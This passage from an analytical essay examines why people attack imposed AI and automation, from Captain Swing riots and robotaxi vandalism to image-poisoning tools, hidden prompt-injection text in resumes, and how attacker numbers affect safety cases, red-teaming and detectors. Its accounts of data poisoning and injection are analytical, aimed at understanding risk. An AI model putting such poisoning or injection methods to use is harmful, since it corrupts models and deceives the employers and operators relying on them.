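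The best statistical evidence on where people broke machines comes from a later wave, the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830 to 1832, when farm labourers destroyed threshing machines that took away their winter work. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements to identify which parishes had the machines, and found that riots were about twice as likely there. To test whether the machines caused the riots, they also compared parishes by soil, since heavy soils affected how useful the machines were but had no other obvious connection with unrest, and the result held. There was less rioting where labourers could find other work, and more where the enclosure of common land had made them poorer.

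This fits the idea that people attack what they cannot escape. But labourers who could find other jobs also lost less when the machines arrived, so the pattern doesn't show whether labourers resented having no alternative or only losing wages.

### Robotaxis

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began testing vans in Chandler, Arizona, in 2017. Safe Home Alabama's *Wielding Rocks and Knives, Arizonans Attack Self-Driving Cars*, a repost of an older press report, reports nearly two dozen attacks there in two years.

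The clearest link between attacks and a disputed rollout comes from San Francisco in 2023. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reports that complaints about the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise had accumulated for months, including dozens from emergency responders about blocked roads and disrupted scenes. After a contentious public hearing, the state regulator still allowed both companies to charge the public for rides. That summer, masked protesters disabled cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods. An NPR story on RallyPoint describes two of them checking that nobody was inside before they cycled away.

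These protesters gained nothing and chose a method that did no lasting damage, so theft and ordinary vandalism are poor explanations. They also belonged to a campaign with public demands. But the campaign had promoted the cones in July, before the regulator's vote in August, so losing that vote can't have started the protests.

Later attacks are harder to interpret. In February 2024, a crowd celebrating the Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown set fire to an empty Waymo. Future of Being Human's *Setting fire to self-driving cars won’t help build a better future* (2024) acknowledges growing hostility to the cars in the city but calls it "simply too convenient" to treat the fire as a public backlash. Festive crowds also damage things other than self-driving cars. InsideEVs' *Pedestrians Attack Waymo Self-Driving Cars In Arizona, California* describes people jumping on a Waymo and spray-painting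 it in July 2022, shortly after a popular street skateboarding event. A Waymo specialist was on board and the car was in manual mode, so the attackers may not have cared whether it was driving itself.

Fortune (2025) reported that people damaged at least six Waymos in Los Angeles in June 2025 during protests against federal immigration raids. Several motives are plausible. 404 Media reported that slogans on the cars insulted the immigration agency, not Waymo, but noted that Los Angeles police had obtained footage from a Waymo while investigating a hit-and-run. According to Time, some social media users thought protesters saw the cars as part of police surveillance, while the Wall Street Journal reported that people had attacked them partly to block traffic. Waymo said it had no reason to believe that anyone had targeted its cars specifically, and that some of them had been dropping off passengers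 nearby, according to eWeek's *Waymo Robotaxis Torched in LA Protests*.

Resentment of surveillance is a plausible motive, and it would be a real grievance about legitimacy. WHYY's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* mentions critics who had accused the authorities of using Waymo's cars as a mobile surveillance platform. But people also destroyed Lime electric scooters during the protests, which suggests some of them attacked whatever was within reach. An empty car is also convenient for blocking a road because it has no driver to argue or fight back.

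Some of the highest counts come from one person acting repeatedly. Time reports that prosecutors charged a man in July 2024 with slashing the tyres of 17 Waymos in San Francisco. In Denver, police blame one man for at least 30 eggings since Waymo launched there in September 2026. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, adds that the man reportedly blocked the cars with traffic cones and his own Toyota. In the formula for total attack, Denver has a tiny attempt rate and one very persistent attacker, so the 30 incidents are almost no evidence of how the city's other residents feel.

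The Denver man's car belonged to a company that leases to rideshare drivers. If he drives for a living, Waymo is his competitor. But taking one robotaxi off the road for cleaning would help every driver in Denver slightly, and little of that benefit would go to him. Like the Luddites, he would be taking a personal risk for a mostly collective gain, which suggests that anger was part of his motive even if money was too.

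Other lone attacks have no known motive. *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) describes a shirtless man's attack on a Waymo in East Hollywood. The attack could have had many causes unrelated to AI.

The law professor Ryan Calo offers an explanation for attacks on robotaxis that doesn't require a grievance. In Tech Policy Lab's *Waymos’ lack of humanity may help rationalize violence, Co-Director says* (2025), he argues that the cars are more thrilling to vandalise than a mailbox, and easier to attack because they don't look like people. This resembles the finding that people feel less guilty about cheating machines. A city could test his explanation by comparing how often people damage robotaxis and ordinary unattended cars on the same streets, then checking whether the difference grows after regulators approve an expansion that residents opposed. The existing incident counts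 can't support either comparison without the number of cars on the road.

### Delivery robots

Delivery robots are easier targets than cars because they are small, slow and unable to get up after a fall. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes a crowd in Los Angeles pounding a robot, a man in Miami trying to throw one off a bridge, and people kicking robots and tipping them over throughout 2026. It describes individual cases and gives no total number of attacks.

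The attackers' words suggest resentment of AI, but their motives are unclear. A man in Los Angeles told a robot "You suck" and kicked it, but he was unsteady on his feet and may just have been drunk. Three men in Sacramento filmed themselves slamming a robot onto the pavement and posted the video with the caption "Protecting the world from AI". The caption expresses a grievance, but they may have written it as a joke or to attract viewers. The video got nearly 2.5 million views.

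The case of Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, is much clearer. Wilkins (2026) reports in *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* that she stood in front of a robot in Philadelphia, refused a police order to move, and was arrested. She had done the same to other robots and intended to continue. She told reporters that the robots were taking delivery workers' jobs and that rich companies were casting those workers aside for profit.

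Marvin was not a delivery worker, had nothing to steal and was willing to risk arrest, so personal gain, thrill-seeking and crowd behaviour can't easily explain what she did. Her action was adversarial in effect because it stopped the robot from delivering the food, but it was also open protest. She claimed a right to demonstrate on the pavement, but her stated reason was harm to other people, not mainly that nobody had consulted her about the robots. So consulting residents might not have satisfied her unless it also protected the workers.

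### Automated cameras

Flock Safety, an American company, supplies police with cameras that photograph passing cars and read their number plates. The cameras don't issue speeding fines, so an ordinary driver saves no money by breaking one.

In February 2026 the journalist Brian Merchant reported that people were destroying Flock cameras in several states, amid anger that the data was helping immigration authorities. In La Mesa, California, someone smashed two cameras a few weeks after the city council voted to keep them, although most people at its meeting wanted them removed. The resentment argument predicts this sequence, but one person could have smashed both cameras and might have done so whatever the council decided.

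In Virginia, police charged a man with destroying 13 Flock cameras between April and October 2025. He publicly defended the right to privacy, which suggests a grievance. But he also faced theft charges, and police said he had kept some of the parts, including batteries and solar panels. Keeping the parts is compatible with a political motive, since someone who takes down a camera in protest might also keep what is useful.

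Theft and saving money are harder to rule out as motives in London. In August 2023 the city expanded the zone in which drivers of older, more polluting vehicles pay £12.50 a day, and cameras identify the vehicles. Police recorded 510 crimes against the cameras from April to August that year, including 159 thefts. The expansion was bitterly disputed, but the attackers may have wanted to avoid the charge as much as they resented how the city had introduced it.

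Camera attacks can also be part of a wider revolt. In January 2019 France's interior minister said people had damaged or disabled nearly 60% of the country's speed cameras during the "yellow vest" protests, which began over fuel taxes. The cameras were already unpopular, but the timing suggests anger at the government provoked the damage more than any change in the cameras did.

### Spoiling images for AI training

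Artists can resist image generators by altering their pictures before posting them. Researchers at the University of Chicago have released two free tools that make small changes to a picture, which are hard for people to see but mislead a model that trains on it. Glaze, from 2023, is meant to stop a model from learning an artist's style. Nightshade, from 2024, is meant to corrupt what the model learns about a subject, so that requests for a dog, for example, might eventually produce a cat.

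Glaze and Nightshade suit different motives. An artist who uses Glaze may be protecting their income, because customers who can generate pictures in the artist's style have less reason to pay for the originals. Nightshade does little for the individual artist, whose poisoned pictures are a tiny part of the training data. Using it is therefore closer to sabotage and better evidence of grievance. Its developers say they want to make unlicensed training more expensive, so that companies find it worthwhile to pay artists. Hobsbawm saw the same kind of bargaining in frame-breaking.

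Nightshade had about 250,000 downloads in its first five days, and MIT Technology Review put Glaze's total at about 7.5 million by July 2025. Downloads don't show how many artists kept using the tools or how many altered pictures ended up in training data.

In laboratory tests, Nightshade's developers corrupted a model's response to a particular subject with fewer than 100 poisoned images. Other researchers have since found ways around both tools. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Robert Hönig and colleagues, 2024) showed that simple, widely available image processing could undo much of the protection of Glaze and similar tools. In 2025 Hanna Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, which detected images altered with Nightshade 99.98% of the time and could largely remove the changes.

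These results concern known versions of the tools, and the countermeasures work only if a company applies them. Outsiders can't easily check whether poisoned pictures have affected the latest commercial generators, because companies seldom disclose what they train on or how they filter it. The tools probably do more to express artists' anger and raise the cost of collecting data than to break any current model.

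### Filters against facial recognition

Similar filters exist for people who don't want software to recognise their faces. Users alter their photos before posting them, so that a company that collects them builds a faulty record of the user's face. The software should then fail to match that record to a new, unaltered picture. Fawkes, one of the first such filters, has had nearly a million downloads, according to *The Subversive AI Acceptance Scale (SAIA-8)* (Logas, Garg and colleagues, 2024).

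People seem to like the idea of these filters more than the results. Logas and colleagues had 15 people apply Fawkes, a similar filter called LowKey and two simpler kinds of disguise to their own photos. When the changes were visible, people often disliked how they looked, and when the changes were invisible, they doubted that the filter was doing anything. A person may resent facial recognition enough to download a filter but not enough to post an altered photo they dislike, so downloads may be a poor measure of how much effort people put into resistance.

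A filter also has to defeat both the current recognition system and every future one. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2022), Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that people can't change a photo after a company has copied it, but the company can apply better software to it at any time. They found that Fawkes and LowKey failed against newer models, including some that weren't designed to counter them. Filters from 2020 and 2021 probably don't protect anyone who relies on them today.

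### Coordinated action

One person's altered data rarely affects a model that learns from millions of people, but a group may have more influence. Research on "algorithmic collective action" examines how people can change an algorithm's behaviour by coordinating the data they give it. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) relates this research to an older sociological theory that collective action needs a critical mass of people or money.

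Moritz Hardt and colleagues (2023) estimated how large the group has to be in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. Suppose that a group makes up a share α of the people whose data trains a model. Its members all add the same unusual signal to their data, together with the answer they want the model to give whenever it encounters that signal. If the model fits its data as well as possible, the group succeeds in at least this share of cases:

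1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ

Here ξ is the share of everyone else's data that already contains the signal, and Δ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how strongly that data contradicts the group's answer. In the worst case for the group, Δ is 1. If one in 1,000 other people uses the signal by chance, a group of 1% is still guaranteed to succeed in about 90% of cases, since 1 − 99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.90. For a group of 0.1%, the guarantee falls to almost nothing. A rarer signal lets a smaller group succeed, so coordination matters more than numbers.

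Hardt and colleagues trained a fairly small language model more than 2,000 times on resumes from a freelancing platform to test the theory, and the results closely matched it. Joachim Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated music fans who place a song strategically in their playlists. Fans controlling less than 0.01% of the training data could increase the song's recommendations by up to 40 times.

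Both results come from experiments on existing data. The companies in these experiments don't look for coordinated groups or remove their data, though a real platform might. The results also may not carry over to today's much larger models.

Some real campaigns involve people who depend on a platform. Reis notes that a public list of such efforts includes several by platform workers, such as artists, gig workers and contract workers. In one campaign, called #DeclineNow, American DoorDash drivers encouraged each other to reject low-paying deliveries so that the algorithm would offer higher pay. The app allows drivers to reject orders, so this is closer to a strike than to sabotage. People with no relationship to a platform have more trouble coordinating, because they may not know each other and may not supply any data they can control.

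### What people object to

Oomen and colleagues studied public reactions to seven AI deployments, drawing on social media posts, 70 news articles and 11 press releases or similar statements. Two of the deployments, the victories of IBM's Watson in a quiz show and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in the board game Go, drew mostly admiration, while the other five involved disputes. Oomen and colleagues concluded that people objected less to the technology than to a lack of transparency, consent and influence over how organisations used it. The public forgave errors by AI fairly easily but judged bad choices by the people in charge much more harshly.

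Clearview AI, which provoked the strongest aversion in the news coverage, is the clearest example of a company whose AI affected people who never chose to be users. It copied billions of photos from social media and other websites without asking anyone, and sold facial recognition to more than 600 law enforcement agencies. Users of Apple's voice assistant Siri, by contrast, had agreed to let software process their recordings. They became angry when they learned that human contractors were listening too, so their objection was to the undisclosed listeners rather than to AI.

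The social media numbers should be read more cautiously than this conclusion suggests. The average tone was slightly positive in all seven cases, and it was among the most positive for Ofqual's grading algorithm because many posts celebrated the algorithm's withdrawal. About half the posts were about Siri, while only 346 were about a documentary's AI imitation of the late chef Anthony Bourdain's voice. The study supports the claim that imposing a deployment makes it seem less legitimate, but it did not measure attacks, so it does not support the claim that people who feel this way resort to sabotage.

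### When people protest openly instead

Ofqual's algorithm shows one reason anger may never turn into covert resistance. The pupils had no way to trick it, since it calculated their grades from information they didn't control. But they had an obvious opponent, a clear and immediate loss, and thousands of others in the same position. They protested in public, and the government abandoned the grades within days.

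Pi and colleagues' 43 cases suggest when it is practical to contest an AI system openly. Individuals tend to complain or sue when the system has caused them tangible harm that they can trace to someone. When the harm is spread thinly over many people, public-interest groups often act for them. Unions and professional bodies sometimes object before any harm occurs. Success also depends on how visible the campaign is, whether the organisation has an alternative to the system, and whether anyone can enforce a decision against it. Even successful campaigns often win only partial or reversible changes.

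European regulators fined Clearview, but Pi and colleagues note that the company did not comply, and it had no offices or assets in the European Union. Without enforcement, a person whose objection is upheld can still remain in Clearview's database. Altering one's photos may then seem like the only option left, even though the filters work poorly.

Some people use covert or disruptive action to add pressure to an open campaign, rather than as a last resort after it has failed. Karla Ortiz, an artist who joined a lawsuit against image-generator companies in January 2023, also helped launch Glaze two months later. The cone protesters in San Francisco disabled cars while urging people to object at the regulator's hearing.

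Many American city councils have voted on whether to keep Flock cameras, and researchers could use those votes to study how often failed opposition leads to attacks. They could compare damage before and after the votes in cities that kept the cameras despite strong opposition, in cities that kept them with little opposition, and over the same period in cities that had no vote. If residents attack cameras because the council ignored their objections, damage should rise most in the first group. The rise would have to appear in many cities, because one person can cause all the damage in a single city.

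## What this does to safety assumptions

When a company deploys an AI system, its guess about who will attack the system affects how strong it makes the safeguards, how many alarms it expects its staff to check, and how far it relies on tests before launch. If resentment drives attacks, several common assumptions are open to question: that attackers are few, that their number doesn't depend on how the company deploys the system, that people who must use a system misuse it about as often as volunteers, and that users report faults in good faith.

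Some developers write their assumptions down. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the British government's AI Security Institute advises developers to state which attackers they are considering and what else they assume, and to reassess their safeguards regularly. Most published threat models concern catastrophic misuse of the most capable AI models, such as help with building weapons. Assumptions that are reasonable for that kind of misuse may be wrong for a help desk or a hiring filter.

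### Few attackers, and a fixed number of them

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its plan for managing catastrophic risks, describes potential attackers as individuals and small teams, well-resourced groups, and malicious insiders. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines misuse as threat actors using a model's critical capabilities to cause harm. Both companies have in mind people who already intend harm and want AI to help them. A customer who wants a chatbot to fail because it wasted their time is a different kind of attacker, and is very unlikely to build a weapon in response.

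Attackers are probably rare in that setting but more common in everyday ones. About 1% of resumes contain hidden text, and people made thousands of attempts to trick one car dealer's chatbot.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, explicitly assume a fixed number of attacks. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below some limit. Theirs considers novices who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, and estimates the yearly risk as

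attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success.

The average allows for differences in how long people are willing to keep trying. Safeguards lower the chance of success because people have to spend time getting round them. Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts is the same every year, and the same whether or not the developer releases the AI assistant. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, for example by choosing a high number of attempts.

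The safety case depends on how much risk the assistant adds, and a small rise in the number of attempts can greatly increase that risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people a year make an attempt, and that each has a 1% chance of success without the assistant and 1.2% with it. The assistant then adds 10 × 1.2% − 10 × 1% = 0.02 successes a year. If its release also prompted an eleventh attempt, it would add 11 × 1.2% − 10 × 1% = 0.032, so a 10% rise in attempts would increase the added risk by 60%.

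There is no evidence that resentment would prompt that eleventh attempt at a catastrophe. The assumption becomes doubtful if a company applies it to a system that customers or employees have to use, since some of them may attack because they resent the system itself.

Other threat models let the number of attackers vary. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), that number can depend on how capable AI is. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidance, asks developers to consider attackers' motivations, their willingness to do harm and how many there may be. It also says that misuse depends partly on how companies build models into their products. Safety assumptions therefore do not always treat hostility as fixed. But none of the eight recommendations in the draft's step on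 assessing risk addresses whether a company's own conduct could make people willing to attack.

### How more attempts raise the risk

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give a formula for the chance that at least one of many queries gets a harmful response from a model. If query 1 succeeds with probability p₁, query 2 with probability p₂ and so on, the chance is

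1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If *n* independent attempts each have probability *p* of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An illustrative case is a system with 100,000 users, where each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success.

| Users who try | Attempts by each | Total attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 100 | 10% |
| 1% | 1 | 1,000 | 63% |
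| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 1% | 10 | 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

If 1,000 people each tried once, the effect would be the same as the original 100 each trying ten times. People can also put extra effort into preparation. If each of the 100 made a single attempt but prepared well enough to have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would again be about 63%.

A tenfold rise is far larger than the evidence on resentment supports. In Kessler and Leider's game, imposing a minimum increased by nearly half the share of people who gave almost nothing, and those people were withholding effort, not attacking. If imposition raised attempts by half, from 100 to 150, the chance of at least one success would rise from about 10% to 14%. A company might still care about that increase, but it would probably not have to redesign its safeguards.

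Real attempts aren't independent either, because people copy each other. Suppose the 1,000 attempts consist of only 100 different ideas, each tried by ten people, and an idea either works for everyone or for nobody. The chance that any of them works is then still about 10%. But if one does work, it works for all ten people who tried it and for anyone else who hears about it. Imitators therefore greatly increase the damage after someone finds a flaw, while adding little to the chance of finding one.

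### From volunteers to everyone

Companies often try out a system on volunteers before everyone has to use it. To predict misuse from such a trial, they have to assume that the volunteers behave like everyone else.

Jones and colleagues similarly assume that queries in a test and queries after release come from the same distribution. They point out that real queries may be more likely to cause failures, and that data from an early trial only partly solves this because use changes over time. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. But an AI model had written all the queries from the same kind of prompt, so the two sets matched by design. The result supports extrapolating from a few queries to many, but it doesn't show that forecasts based on volunteers' queries would hold for people who had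 no choice about using the system.

Letting people choose whether to use a system affects who uses it, but the direction of the bias is hard to predict. Customers who hate chatbots will avoid a voluntary trial, so the volunteers will seem friendlier than the average customer. But if people who cheat prefer machines, as they seemed to in Zurich, they may also be overrepresented among the volunteers.

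Suppose a company tests its bot on the 10% of customers who volunteer, and 0.2% of them try to trick it. At that rate, the company would expect 200 attempts from all 100,000 customers. If the rate among the other 90% is actually 0.5%, there will be 470. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the risk of at least one success is 38% instead of the expected 18%.

The evidence casts more doubt on this assumption than on the other three. It could fail even if compulsion made nobody angrier, because a change in who uses the bot would be enough to make the company's forecast wrong.

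### What happens to detectors

More manipulation also changes how well detection works. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose prompt-injection detectors on 10,000 resumes, 100 of which contained hidden text. One detector, DataSentinel, caught 87 of the 100, but only 0.9% of the resumes it flagged contained any. It must have flagged about 9,700 resumes (87 ÷ 0.009), and nearly 9,600 of those had no hidden text.

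False alarms are a problem for any detector that looks for something rare. A detector that caught the same 87 resumes and wrongly flagged just 5% of the honest ones would still raise 495 false alarms, so only 15% of its alarms would be right. But rarity only partly explains DataSentinel's result. It flagged about 97% of the honest resumes, a higher share than of the manipulated ones, so its alarms were right slightly less often than the 1% expected from picking resumes at random.

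It performed so badly because general detectors mostly look for instructions to an AI, while most of the hidden text in real resumes just lists skills or experience. Once software extracts this text, it reads like the rest of the resume. By contrast, about half of the other two general detectors' alarms were right, but they caught only seven and five of the 100.

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors for resumes that look for text software can read but a person can't see. People checked a sample of the flags and estimated that 86% of one detector's flags and 93% of the other's were correct. The test of the general detectors can't show how many manipulated resumes these two miss, because the only manipulated resumes it included were ones both had already flagged.

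If twice as many applicants hid text and DataSentinel treated each kind of resume as before, the results would be roughly as follows:

| | 100 manipulated | 200 manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated resumes caught | 87 | 174 |
| Manipulated resumes missed | 13 | 26 |
| Honest resumes flagged | 9,580 | 9,480 |
| Alarms that are right | 0.9% | 1.8% |

Each alarm would be twice as likely to be right, but the employer would also miss twice as many manipulated resumes. For the resume detector, the share of alarms that are correct would rise from 86% to about 93%. A rise in manipulation therefore makes a good detector's alarms more trustworthy but hardly helps a bad one.

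An inaccurate detector could also create resentment. An employer that acted on DataSentinel's alarms would accuse thousands of honest applicants of cheating. Airport managers similarly gave staff more reason to hide by watching them more closely.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker is an applicant who wants a better result from the resume-screening software. A resentful attacker who wanted to damage the software rather than get the job might act differently, and a resume detector designed around self-interest could miss them.

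### Whether users report faults

Companies also rely on users to tell them what goes wrong. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists support tickets and reporting forms among the ways the company may learn of a safety incident, along with automated monitoring, its own employees, regulators and the press. The U.S. AI Safety Institute expects users to be able to report flaws in models to the companies responsible.

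People don't always report problems with AI systems. Some employees in Writer's 2025 survey had not reported an AI security leak they knew about, and shoppers in Kim and colleagues' research were less willing to report a mistake to an AI checkout than to a cashier. So people may report fewer problems when a machine replaces a person, whether or not anyone resents the change.

The mistakes studied in the research on shoppers favoured the customer. Someone who loses money because of a fault has good reason to complain, however much they dislike the company. An operator that depends on users' reports will therefore tend to learn about faults that hurt users and miss faults that benefit them.

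Losing reports matters most for rare faults. By the same formula as for attacks, if 200 people encounter a fault and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the company has a 98% chance of getting at least one report. If goodwill falls and each person's chance of reporting halves, the company's chance only drops to 87%. But if just 20 people encounter the fault, the same change cuts it from 33% to 18%. A company with good automated monitoring may find the fault anyway, so assuming that users will report faults is most dangerous for small operators that have few other ways to find them.

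### Determined attackers and worst-case design

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes organised operators who combine AI with websites and social media accounts, including a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model. These operators chose to use the models, and would presumably do so however well OpenAI treated its customers. If the gravest misuse comes from people like this, resentment of imposed AI causes little of it.

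Resentful users could still help such people by accident. Clymer and colleagues note that after a release, many more people can look for ways around the safeguards. Most of them don't intend serious harm, but they may share what they find with someone who does. In a simulation with example figures, the risk passed the developer's limit three months after a technique that defeats all the safeguards became available. The simulation assumes that news of the technique doesn't change the number or timing of attempts. That assumption is questionable for ordinary chatbots, since many people visited the car dealer's site after seeing screenshots of its bot.

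But those visitors had no grievance, which weakens this reply. Resentful users of a famous public chatbot probably find few flaws that hobbyists wouldn't find anyway. They could matter more for a company's internal tool or a benefits system, where hardly anyone would look for flaws for fun.

Many security engineers would say that public resentment doesn't affect their work, because a system should withstand the worst plausible attacker. They are right if one successful attack could kill thousands of people, and the developer should then plan for a capable attacker even if surveys find no resentment.

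But most deployments can't justify designing fully for the worst case. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends safeguards in proportion to the risk, and a company can't judge what is proportionate without some idea of how many people will attack. The number of staff a company needs to check alarms or refund claims also depends on how many ordinary users misbehave, which it can't estimate by planning for the worst attacker.

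Safeguards can also provoke resentment. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case checks users' identities, blocks suspicious requests and bans accounts. Customers might accept this from a service that could help someone make a weapon, but not from one that tracks parcels. Falk and Kosfeld found that guarding against selfish people can reduce the goodwill of generous ones. Strict safeguards will probably do the least harm where people can see the danger, because people resent control less when the reason for it is obvious.

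Another objection is that resentful people rarely try hard. Ashley Beauchamp spent ten minutes on the DPD bot, and most applicants who hide text only list skills. But even weak attempts add up. Suppose 100 capable attackers each have a 0.1% chance of success, and 900 annoyed users join them, each with a 0.01% chance. The chance of at least one success rises from about 10% to 17%. If a flaw takes real expertise to find, the annoyed users may add practically nothing to that chance. Shallow attacks are therefore mainly a problem for systems that are easy to fool.

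### Can paid testers stand in for resentful users?

Developers often use a red team, a group of people who try to get around a system's safeguards so that the developers can fix the weaknesses. If the red team attacks the system as resentful users would, the developers may not need to know much about resentment.

Testers need a reason to try hard. Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a wage plus a bonus for success, and paying members of the public only when they succeed. To prevent boredom, the developer would drop contractors who do much worse than the rest. Testers should not own shares in the company, because shareholders might go easy on a product whose release would make them money. Anthropic plans to improve its internal testing until its team finds more weaknesses than all participants in its public reward programmes combined.

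Paid testers can stand in for resentful users when measuring how easily a system breaks, but not how many people want to break it. Their incentives may well make them try harder than almost any angry customer, but all of them are hired to attack the system, so their attempt rate is 100% by design. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, testers show how long it takes to get round the safeguards, while experts estimate how many people will try and how much time they will spend.

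Testers may also overlook what resentful users would try. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Of these, 190 used automated attackers, which have no grievances. Incentives for human testers ranged from fixed pay and prizes to appeals to help make AI safer. A tester who volunteers to make AI safer has nearly the opposite motive to a user who wants the company to withdraw it.

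Feffer and colleagues then rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and gave them to an AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when the instructions defined the harm. Human testers might respond differently, but the experiment supports the idea that a test's results depend on what its organisers ask for. Organisers who ask testers only to extract dangerous information are unlikely to learn how a frustrated customer would embarrass the company.

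A company could instruct testers to act like customers who want it to regret installing the bot. This might reveal different weaknesses, though the testers would not actually be angry. The company could also study real users. Researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) commonly became interested in red teaming after seeing people get round safeguards and share the conversations online. One team collected forum discussions to study how people did this. Forums show what real people try, but they overrepresent those who enjoy showing off their tricks.

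Little research on attacks examines the people involved. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on attacks that mislead AI models and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human topics. The six topics they looked for included trust in AI and its effect on people's decisions, but not attackers' motives, so the count doesn't show how much research exists on why people attack.

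Fan and colleagues focus mainly on people who use AI to make decisions. They argue that fooling the AI isn't enough for an attack to succeed, because the person using it may notice the mistake and overrule it. Resentment could strengthen or weaken this defence. An employee who distrusts a compulsory tool may check its output more carefully and catch an outsider's attack, while one who wants the tool to fail may notice the attack and say nothing.

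## Choosing whether and how to deploy

An operator can try to reduce the number of hostile users by changing how it introduces a system, or by not introducing it.

| Measure | Cause of resistance it addresses | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Not deploying | All of them | People lose a service that would have helped them |
| Offering a human alternative | Loss of choice | Honest users leave and cheats stay with the machine |
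| Giving notice | Anger at secrecy | People learn what to target, or trust the operator less |
| Consulting those affected | Having no say | Ignored advice causes more anger than silence |
| Explaining the purpose | Feeling distrusted | The explanation shows people how to beat the system |
| Limiting what is collected | Intrusion | The system makes more mistakes |
| Allowing appeal | Harm that nobody answers for | Cheats appeal too |
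| Punishing subversion | Easy gain | Honest people get accused, and anger finds another outlet |

Most research on these measures collected people's opinions. Fewer studies recorded what people did, and many of those did not involve AI.

### Keeping a person in the service

An operator that doesn't impose a system avoids resentment of it, and keeping a person in the job also discourages the ordinary dishonesty seen in the Zurich coin tosses. But not deploying a system can hurt the people that choice is meant to protect. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers and 18% more people starting work, and applicants rated them about as highly as human ones.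 Of the applicants given a choice, 78% chose the AI.

This field experiment counts against the idea that people always resent AI they didn't choose. Applicants may have minded less because people still judged them. The study also didn't measure cheating, so a few more applicants might have tried to fool the AI when they had no alternative. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI, which again suggests that offering a choice changes who uses it.

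A human alternative should stop people from tricking a bot just to get past it, provided they can reach the human. Companies can easily misjudge whether customers can. Many track a "deflection rate", the share of requests that never reach staff, but *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?*, a blog post by the software vendor Unless, points out that this rate also rises when customers give up.

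### Telling people about the system

Telling people about an AI deployment in advance should prevent the anger of finding out later, but it can also change their behaviour for other reasons. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, ran an online experiment with 566 people who played borrowers. An investor could keep 10 units of money or lend them. If the investor lent them, the borrower received 30 units and could repay any amount, including nothing. An algorithm used borrowers' survey answers to predict whether they would repay more than 10.

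Borrowers who did not know about any prediction repaid 12.15 units on average. When borrowers considered a case where the investor had lent to them despite seeing a prediction that they would be selfish, they repaid 9.13, about 25% less. Repayment rose to 13.45 when the investor had seen a favourable prediction. Wrong predictions caused these changes. Borrowers who were generous by their own account repaid 31% less if the algorithm predicted they would be selfish, while correct predictions made no significant difference.

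Resentment probably doesn't explain this, because the borrowers had little reason to punish an investor who had trusted them. They seem to have concluded that the investor expected little, since the effect almost disappeared once Bauer and Gill allowed for what borrowers thought investors expected. This explanation resembles Schnedler and Vadovic's account of why control backfires. The effect can also mislead operators, because people moved towards their scores and so made the algorithm look 19% more accurate than it was without disclosure. A bank that tells customers their risk scores should therefore let them correct mistakes before the scores influence their behaviour.

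There is better evidence for explaining why a system exists. In Greenberg's study, factory workers stole less when an executive explained their pay cut at length. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation for a removed post were less likely to have later posts removed. Automated explanations worked about as well as those from human moderators. But the study was observational, and moderators may have explained removals more often to users who seemed willing to learn.

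Explaining exactly how a system scores people is riskier. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight paid people in Kenya according to how they used their phones, and people changed their phone use to suit the rules they were told. Rules designed to anticipate these changes worked better. Secrecy is also risky, because students in Paderborn told bigger lies to an algorithm when they didn't know its rules. An operator can often explain the system's purpose, the kinds of data it uses and how to appeal without publishing the exact thresholds.

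### Giving people a say

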